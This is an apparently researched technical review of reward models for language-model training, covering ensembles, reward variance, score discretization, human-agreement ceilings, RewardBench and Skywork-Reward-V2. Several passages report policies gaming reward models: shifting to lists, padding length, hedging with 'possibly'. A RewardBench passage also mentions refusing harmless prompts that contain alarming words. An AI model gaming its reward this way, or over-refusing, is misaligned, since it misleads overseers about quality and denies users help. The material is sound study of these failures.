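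Reward models trained on different data can have similar average scores on a benchmark but very different scores in individual categories. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, present a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts in six categories. They also trained many reward models, some from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on two different public datasets. The best models from the two datasets had similar averages, 63.5 and 66.7, but the first scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on recognising answers that stay on topic, while the second scored 62.9 and 93.7.

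### How far averaging helps

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, called ensembling. Each score can be treated as the answer's true value plus an error shared by all the models and an error specific to that model. If the model-specific errors are independent, averaging five models cuts the variance from those errors to a fifth but leaves the shared error unchanged. If both kinds of error have a variance of 1, averaging five models reduces the total from 2 to 1.2, and adding more models can't bring it below 1.

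The scores have no fixed zero point, so each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. These shifts don't matter when taking the mean across models, because the mean of the constants is just another constant, but they can distort the minimum or median. If one model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4 and another scores them 101.2 and 100.4, the minimum always comes from the first model and the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss, 0.01 × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

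They compared ensembles of five models that differed in their pretraining seeds with ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. A larger reward model judged how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy. With the largest models and the mean as the combined score, the win rates were:

| Scores used for selection | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 chatbot answers |
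|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors it was supposed to detect. Judgments from PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, also favoured the ensembles over single models, but for chatbot answers they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble. Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and the extra benefit on this task is uncertain.

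Even in the ensembles with different pretraining, the members shared large errors. Among the human-labelled chatbot answers, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the post. The policy that had to produce faithful summaries wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer that could be wrong. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles express uncertainty well for text near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but that far from it all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence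 that a score is right, especially for unusual text.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that is optimal for the models' mean reward. This is the desired policy if the models' errors average out to zero, but if the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only reproduces that bias more exactly.

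### How widely scores spread over a policy's answers

A reward model could be repeatable, agree with every other model and rank all answers correctly, and still be a poor one to train with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the reward variance for a prompt x and a policy π as

V(x) = the average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² over answers y drawn from π

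where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. This is the same as half the average squared margin between two answers drawn independently from the policy. Since only margins matter, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves V(x) unchanged.

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. If a reward model gives 1 to one particular correct proof and −1 to everything else, the reward variance is 1 for a policy that writes this proof half the time. For a policy that writes it once in ten thousand attempts, the variance is 0.0004, because nearly all of its answers get the same score.

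A policy improves in training by following the gradient of its expected score. For one prompt, leaving out the penalty, the gradient is the average over the policy's answers of

(r(x, y) − r̄(x)) × ∇ log π(y|x)

The second factor is the direction in which the weights must change to make the answer more probable, and the first determines how strongly to push. If all the probable answers have nearly the same score, every push is close to zero. This alone wouldn't prove that training is slow, since a small gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because the higher derivatives also shrink when the reward variance is low. Their theorem says that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

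constant × V^(−1/3)

V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the network, the penalty, the maximum answer length and the size of the improvement. The bound applies to both the score used in training and the true quality of the answers.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four answers to a prompt. The table lists them from worst to best, with scores from two reward models.

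| | Worst answer | Second worst | Second best | Best answer | Pairwise accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.000125 |
| Model B | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 83% | 0.44 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while model B swaps the two middle answers. If this were the only training prompt, V^(−1/3) would be 20 for model A and 1.3 for model B, so the minimum training time would be about fifteen times as long with the more accurate model.

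These are lower limits, and a high variance does not guarantee fast progress. But the initial speed can be calculated for a simplified policy that stores one adjustable number per answer. If the true values of the four answers are evenly spaced and there is no penalty, expected quality initially rises 45 times as fast with model B as with model A. Model B's mistake about the middle answers has little effect, because training on its scores still makes the worst answer much less likely and the best one more likely.

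The paper proves that, for this simplified kind of policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one very good answer far above all others. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy important, because an inaccurate model is more likely to push the policy toward bad answers if training goes on long enough. The result also applies only to gradient-based training. In best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

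### Testing the theorem on language models

The theorem assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a few samples, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. They used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many pairs came from the policy itself (Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters) and how many from a public dataset of other models' answers. A sixth, artificial reward model used ArmoRM's own scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking but removed nearly all the spread on those prompts.

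| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial model with little spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

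The artificial model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, some of the trained models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training directly on that score did. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off earlier under these models, and in some cases it could fall.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain (−0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on other models' answers), partly because the comparison included an artificial model designed to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

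The link was weaker in the repeated experiments. The correlation for variance alone was 0.41 with a smaller policy of 1 billion parameters, 0.39 with a different reward model in place of ArmoRM, and 0.26 with a policy fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. That fine-tuning left all five trained reward models with similar variances. Combining variance with accuracy raised the correlations to 0.89, 0.73 and 0.29, respectively. Because each comparison included so few reward models, the experiments give stronger support to the claim that very low variance slows training than to any precise ranking by variance.

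A further experiment used four public reward models and several policies. Two of the reward models were RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scored 74.5 on RewardBench, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 90.9. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that the team had fine-tuned, RM-Tulu-V2-8B worked better, raising the true reward by 0.320 compared with 0.278 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B worked better for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, raising the true reward by 0.124 compared with 0.097. The reward variance of RM-Tulu-V2-8B was half as large for Meta's version as for the team's, at 0.30 compared with 0.60.

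RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance of the four reward models for every policy, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers. Training the fine-tuned Llama model with RM-Gemma-2B raised the score from that reward model by 0.898, the largest gain of the four, but raised the true reward by 0.274, the smallest.

### What normalisation changes

Multiplying all the scores by ten makes their variance a hundred times larger, but this isn't enough to fix a low-variance problem because it adds no information. In the penalised objective, it has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty's strength β by ten. Since training estimates the gradient from a small sample of answers, a larger scale also increases the sampling noise. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as without it.

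Comparing reward variances therefore makes sense only if the scores are on a common scale. The team sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, computed the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's 5,000 scores, and used them to normalise that model's scores. This removes differences in overall scale but not differences in variance between prompts. If a reward model clearly separates the answers to some prompts but gives nearly equal scores to the answers to others, as the artificial model did, the scores for each prompt in the second group still have very little variance after normalisation.

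Normalising each prompt separately has a stronger effect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and normally divides the result by their standard deviation. In the example with four answers, model A's scores become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and model B's become −1.55, 0.72, −0.19 and 1.02. Both sets now have a variance of 1, which removes the fifteenfold difference between them. Model A is now the better model to train with because it ranks the answers correctly.

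The same division can also do harm. If the four answers are equally good and the gaps of 0.01 are just noise, the algorithm enlarges the gaps until they count as much as a real difference in quality would on another prompt.

### Spread between equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* addresses that case and replies directly to the work on reward variance. Viswanathan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, argue that the source of the spread matters more than its size. Spread between good and bad answers helps a policy learn, but when the answers are equally good, it gives the policy something irrelevant to pursue.

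Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament has several events, so there are several correct answers. These are some of the scores from Skywork V1, a widely used discriminative reward model:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes, men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes, women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes, women's doubles | −8.2 |
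| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes, men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes, men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Hsieh and Strýcová won the same final as partners, yet their scores are 6.5 apart. Farah, who won the men's doubles with Cabal, scores below Sock, who didn't win anything that year. If a policy gave these seven names equally often, the reward variance would be large, at 63. But about 60 percent of it would come from differences among the correct names or between the two wrong ones, and only 40 percent from the difference between correct and wrong names.

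The paper replaces accuracy with two measures to separate the two kinds of spread. Both count any score difference up to a tolerance ε as a tie.

- Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that the scores of two equally good answers differ by no more than ε. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

On the Wimbledon prompt, with all eight names in the paper's example and a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83 percent. It fails on two of the twelve pairs of a correct and a wrong name, and both involve Farah. Its specificity is just 25 percent.

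A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and zero specificity. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a whole number u, and the model's score is u plus an error between −½ and ½. Better answers then always score higher, so discriminative ability at zero tolerance is 100 percent. But two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score, so specificity is zero. A tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. If the errors are spread evenly over the interval, the best compromise is a tolerance of ⅔. Discriminative ability between neighbouring levels of quality is then 78 percent, and specificity is 89 percent.

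Rounding every score to the nearest whole number would make both 100 percent. This is the theoretical case for replacing continuous scores with a few levels. It requires the errors to be smaller than half the gap between good and bad answers. The Wimbledon scores don't meet that condition, because no threshold puts Farah in the upper group and Sock in the lower one. The paper also proves that when errors follow a bell curve, grouping improves the average of the two measures but doesn't bring it to 100 percent.

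### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Most benchmarks can't detect oversensitivity, because every test pair has one answer labelled as better. The Ties category in RewardBench 2 is an exception. It has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand with some help from AI models.

The scoring has two parts. The accuracy part, worth 60 percent, requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. The margin part, worth 40 percent, requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. If the correct colours score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.0, the model passes on accuracy but fails on margin, because 0.2 is smaller than 0.8.

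When the benchmark appeared in 2025, a discriminative model from the Skywork V2 series had the highest overall average, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on Ties. A 70-billion-parameter discriminative model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.3 on Ties. Among generative judges, LMUnit scored 90.6 on Ties and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2. So neither type of reward model is consistently better at giving similar scores to equally good answers.

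Ties scores were also less useful than scores in most other categories for predicting how well a reward model would choose among 16 answers on standard tests. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the tests, none of which directly required the skill that Ties measures. Some researchers leave the category out. *Beyond Rubrics*, for instance, does so because prompts with several correct answers don't fit its set-up of one chosen and three rejected answers.

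### Grouping scores before training

Viswanathan and colleagues propose a correction that works with an existing reward model. It groups answers with similar scores and gives every answer in a group the same reward. To decide which scores count as similar, it estimates the uncertainty of each score using dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. The method runs the reward model four times on each answer, with 2 percent of the units switched off each time. This deliberately makes the normally repeatable scores vary between runs, and the method uses the standard deviation of the four scores as the uncertainty.

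For each pair of answers, the method computes the probability that their true scores differ by at most Δ, treating the uncertainty as a bell curve. Answers may share a group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 and the required probability was 80 percent. The method then ranks the groups by average score and assigns them whole-number rewards in that order.

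Suppose dropout gives each of the seven Wimbledon scores a standard deviation of 2. Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 apart, and the probability that their scores are really within 10 is 86 percent, so they can share a group. For Djokovic and Cabal, who are 14.1 apart, the probability is only 7 percent. The upper group contains Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, and the lower group contains Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis. Training a policy on the grouped rewards no longer favors Djokovic over Hsieh. But because grouping removes distinctions whether or not they are correct, Cabal also loses his lead over the wrong names, Sock and Hingis.

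Tests on the Ties subset show the same trade-off. The first two measures below allow a tolerance of about a tenth of the spread of scores on each prompt. Each cell gives the result for the original scores, then for the grouped scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Standard Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
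| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Grouping improved the average of discriminative ability and specificity for all four models but worsened their standard scores. The standard score drops sharply because a single correct answer in the same group as a wrong one fails the accuracy part. Whether grouping is an improvement depends on how bad it is to separate equal answers compared with failing to separate unequal ones. Simply averaging the four dropout scores didn't help, so the benefit comes from the grouping.

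Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward in their experiments with reward variance. But ArmoRM has a specificity of 35 percent, so it often gives different scores to equally good answers. Some of the gains and losses in "true" reward may therefore not have been differences in quality.

Viswanathan and colleagues then ran a more direct test by training policies. In a controlled experiment, they built preference data in which most pairs rewarded following precise instructions and a small share rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". When hedging made up 20 percent of the pairs, a policy trained on the original scores hedged more and more, and its success at following instructions eventually declined. Asked to solve a riddle, it eventually scattered "possibly" through its answer. A policy trained with grouped rewards settled on a sensible answer and hedged much less.

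In a more realistic experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on a mixture of maths problems, precise instructions and ordinary chatbot requests, using only reward model scores. Four reward models, two penalty strengths and three tests gave 24 comparisons, each averaged over three runs. The paper counts a difference only if it exceeds one standard deviation. By that criterion, grouped rewards did better in 10 comparisons and no worse in the other 14. Training with grouped rewards took about 15 percent longer.

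One standard deviation is a lenient criterion with three runs, and it can also hide losses. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty gave a score of 51.6 with the original rewards and 33.4 with grouped ones. This counted as no difference because one of the grouped runs had collapsed and the standard deviation was 28. The largest gains came from avoiding such collapses with ArmoRM, where grouping raised the MATH score from 19.1 to 38.0 with the weaker penalty and from 20.8 to 45.1 with the stronger one. Both grouped scores are still below the 47.2 that the language model scored before this training. The evidence for grouping is clearer with GRM, where the score with the weaker penalty rose from 39.5 to 45.9 and the standard deviations were below 1.5.

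## How well these models predict human preferences

A pairwise accuracy of 75 percent can be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how often the people labeling the pairs agree with each other. When two people choose different answers from the same pair, no reward model can match both.

### How often people agree

The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowd workers about 63 percent of the time.

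People still agree only moderately when they compare answers from newer models. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. It excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed with each other. The other five reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63 percent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 on a similar scale. That corresponds to 84 percent agreement if each answer wins half the time.

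People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the team tested its models only on pairs marked "much better", which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

### From agreement to a ceiling on accuracy

*TripScore* (2025), a study of automatic scoring for travel plans, shows how to turn agreement between people into a limit on measured accuracy. Assume that every pair has one right label and that each person finds it with probability r, independently of the others. With two possible labels, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

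agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

For the InstructGPT labelers, this gives the 16 percent error rate mentioned earlier, so r = 0.84. Even a perfect reward model would match a labeler's choice only 84 percent of the time. At 63 percent agreement, the maximum is 75 percent.

The same reasoning can correct a measured accuracy. A model that is right with probability m matches a labeler with probability

m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

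The InstructGPT reward model's accuracy on familiar labelers is 0.724. Setting this expression equal to that value gives m = 0.83, almost the same as a single labeler's 0.84. Using several labels per pair raises the ceiling, because a majority of three such labelers would be right 93 percent of the time.

*TASTE* (2026) presents a dataset of graphic designs with five votes per pair and uses those votes to calculate a ceiling on accuracy. A randomly chosen rater is on the majority side 80 percent of the time when the vote is 4 to 1, and 60 percent of the time when it is 3 to 2. The average over the dataset, 74.1 percent, is the ceiling. The paper treats any accuracy above 78 percent on this data as a likely sign that test answers leaked into training or that the labels are faulty.

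### Disagreement that isn't error

These calculations treat a minority vote as a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual votes from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that most disagreements had other causes. Leaving aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators favoured opposite answers in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that differences over the right amount of detail played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual errors or broken output played a part in 14 and 24 percent. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53, so which is better depends on how much the person wants to read.

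Reward models trained in the usual way barely distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs they agree on. One such model, trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings, had an average margin of 1.57 between the two answers' scores when annotators agreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favor one group's preferences almost as strongly as preferences everyone shares.

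*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no preference between the two answers they are shown and pick one because the task requires it. If so, a reward model's accuracy on those labels would be a poor measure of how well it predicts human preferences.

A developer could train only on pairs where annotators agree. In an experiment on summaries, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that high-agreement pairs produced good reward models and low-agreement pairs produced the worst. But people agree most when one summary is much better than the other, and such pairs can teach a model to rely on superficial signs of quality.

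### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

A benchmark can get around the ceiling by using pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) does this. In its Chat section, most pairs match a strong chatbot's answer with a weaker one's. The Chat-Hard section includes answers that read well but respond to a slightly different question. The Safety section has dangerous requests, where a refusal should win, and harmless requests containing alarming words, where a refusal should lose. The Reasoning section pairs correct programs and maths solutions with faulty ones. The benchmark reports pairwise accuracy, so guessing gives 50 percent.

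The original benchmark also had a fifth section, counted at half weight, with test pairs from older human preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on those datasets at 60 to 70 percent because annotators disagreed with each other. The leading discriminative models in their table scored between 74 and 97 percent on Reasoning, but only between 71 and 76 percent on the older preference data. We would expect this if label noise limited the scores more than model quality did. Implicit reward models scored only 48 to 56 percent on this section, although several of them did well on the rest.

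Scores on the four main sections soon rose to about 95, which left little room to tell good models apart. Malik and colleagues therefore made RewardBench 2 harder. Except in the Ties category, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the right one must score highest, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. About 70 percent of the prompts are real users' questions that had not been published before. Labelling methods vary by category. A program checks instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", two language models have to agree on whether an answer is factually accurate, and people checked every maths item. Malik and colleagues avoided preference votes because they are subjective. The benchmark therefore measures whether a reward model picks the correct, safe or relevant answer, which isn't necessarily the one people would choose.

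Leading models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, partly because they must rank the correct answer above three wrong answers instead of one. A model that ranks the correct answer above any single wrong answer 95 percent of the time would rank it above all three 86 percent of the time if its errors were independent. INF-ORM, a discriminative model with 70 billion parameters, fell further than that, from 95.1 to 76.5, so the questions must be harder as well.

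The 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model led the 2025 standings with an overall score of 84.1, but its scores varied widely by category. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic and 96.7 on safety, compared with 77.6 on maths and 66.3 on following precise instructions. An experimental version later reached 86.5 overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a generative judge, scored 89.8 on maths, and much stronger language models have come out since.

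### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, attributed the slow progress of open reward models to their training data. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Changing the loss hadn't helped much, at least among variants of the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. The team trained the new models with the plain ranking loss and put nearly all its effort into the data.

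The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 percent of the pairs contain text written by language models. Many of the labels were unreliable, so the team split the checking between people and models.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. People then labelled a "gold" set. They could use search engines, run code and consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

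In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. They then looked for new pairs to label that were similar to the gold pairs the model did poorly on. They added eight new pairs for each gold pair the model ranked wrongly, four for each it ranked correctly with a probability of 0.6, and one for each it ranked correctly with a probability of 0.9.

Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or one for every 400 pairs in the collection. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents.

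The second stage used no human labour. The team trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. A pair with its original label could stay if this "gold" model agreed with the label and either the best model from the first stage or the language model judges also agreed. The two stages left 26 million pairs for training. For the experimental version, the team also used pairs from the other 14 million, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

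The table gives the results on seven benchmarks, with two earlier models for comparison. PPE Preference contains 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench test whether a model recognises correct answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, using labels from GPT-4 that humans checked. RM-Bench tests whether a model can judge answers without being swayed by their style.

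| Model | Average | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 70.5 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 93.8 | 75.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 73.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 85.2 | 61.3 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 90.3 | 68.3 |
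| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 93.4 | 75.5 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 93.7 | 78.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 74.7 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 84.1 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with swapped pairs | 88.6 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 86.5 |

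The smallest model has about the same average score as the earlier model with 27 billion parameters, but it is ahead on five benchmarks and far behind on both versions of RewardBench. In the Ties category of RewardBench 2, it scores 34.0 and the larger model scores 82.6.

Only PPE Preference consists entirely of ordinary users' votes, and the best model predicts 79.8 percent of them. If those votes were as noisy as the InstructGPT labels, no model could be expected to predict more than 84 percent, and the best model would be picking the right answer 94 percent of the time. That seems high, though Arena users may be more consistent than the InstructGPT labelers. On the team's own held-out pairs, the standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for GPT-4o.

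### How far the data explains the gains

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of curating an early version of the data. These are the average benchmark scores at the start and after eight rounds:

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus swapped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

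More data alone helped very little. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs didn't beat the model trained on the starting data. About 290,000 curated pairs, however, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the best earlier model, which had 70 billion parameters. A model trained on all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset.

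How much human labels helped depended heavily on how the annotators worked. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and chatbots. People without language model tools reproduced only 81 percent of the gold labels on objective questions and 76 percent on subjective ones. About three-quarters of the pairs in the collection were objective, mostly requests for information, code and maths. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better fact-checking, and less from a better understanding of taste.

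But data quality can't be the whole explanation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 6.5 points higher on average than the Qwen3 model of the same size, though both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Malik and colleagues also found that the base model had a large effect. In maths, their reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

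The swapped pairs are harder to assess. People agreed with the swap in 92 percent of a random sample of swapped pairs, so most of the original labels in that sample were wrong. But the team did not examine the discarded pool thoroughly, and warns that some of the new labels may be noisy or reflect judgments that few people share.

Overlap between the training data and the benchmarks could also inflate the scores, so the team tested for it. They removed every training example that shared a sequence of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. In a stricter check, they searched prompts and answers for shared sequences as short as five, used a language model to filter out coincidental matches, and found no further contamination. This method can miss paraphrases.

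A check for shared prompts also can't detect the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. A reward model trained only on 100,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena scored 69.4 on PPE Preference, the best result of any single public dataset, but averaged just 61.7 across the seven benchmarks. Including such votes in a training mixture would raise a model's score on PPE Preference even if no prompts were shared.

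### Which preferences improve with scale

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models improve steadily with more data and larger networks, as language models do. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, treating the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. They then tracked the ranking loss on existing test sets.

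The loss fell steadily at every model size on answers with planted errors and on well-written answers that did not answer the question. On the six tests that used questions with a known correct answer, improvement depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones, including graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

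On tests of subjective preferences, more training data didn't help models of any size. The loss soon levelled off or rose, whether the test labels came from Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The team suspects that forum voters and these judges want different things, particularly in style. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model did best on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help.

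Label noise could produce part of the same pattern. If 16 percent of labels are wrong, a model that always prefers the right answer by a margin of 1.6 has an average loss of 0.44. Raising the margin to 3 increases the loss to 0.53, because each wrong label adds more to it, but accuracy stays the same. The loss may therefore rise because the model has become too confident, even if its choices are no worse.

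The Skywork results, which measure accuracy, look more favourable. Accuracy on Arena votes rose from 65.3 percent for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.6 percent for the one with 8 billion. The studies differ in both data and measure, so they don't show whether taste is harder to learn or whether forum votes are a poor source of data about it.

Forum votes carry some general information about preferences. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from the mathematics site alone predicted 62.9 percent of Arena votes, the same share as a model trained on pairs from all of StackExchange. But as preparation for further training, forum votes helped more with judging correctness than with predicting preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, with and without training it on forum votes first. The forum training raised accuracy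 from 64.8 to 66.7 percent on Arena votes and from 69.9 to 77.2 percent on competition maths, with style controlled in both cases.

### What developers use

In 2025, the WorldPM team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, used the fine-tuned reward model with GRPO in its training pipeline. It reports gains of 4 to 8 percent on internal evaluations over training without WorldPM. DeepSeek also kept reward models for the general-purpose part of R1's training that year, but rewarded maths and code by checking the results.

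Liu and colleagues also report that the field uses rules for maths and code, and learned reward models for open-ended answers. These accounts are from 2025, and practice may have changed as language models became better judges.

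## Length, formatting and tone as shortcuts

A reward model can rank many pairs correctly from the form of the answers alone. In most preference datasets, longer answers and answers with lists win more often. A reward model that has learned these tendencies lets a policy easily raise its score without answering any better.

### A test that holds the content fixed

People also like detail and clear layout, often for good reasons. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. A correlation between length and score is therefore weak evidence that the model overvalues length. A better test changes the feature, keeps the content, and compares the change in score with what people prefer. If y′ is the rewritten version of answer y, the model predicts that a share σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)) of people will prefer y′. If this is well above the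 actual share, the model relies too much on the feature. For example, if 60 percent of people prefer the version with bullet points, the matching score difference is about 0.41. A model with a difference of 2 predicts 88 percent, so it overvalues bullet points.

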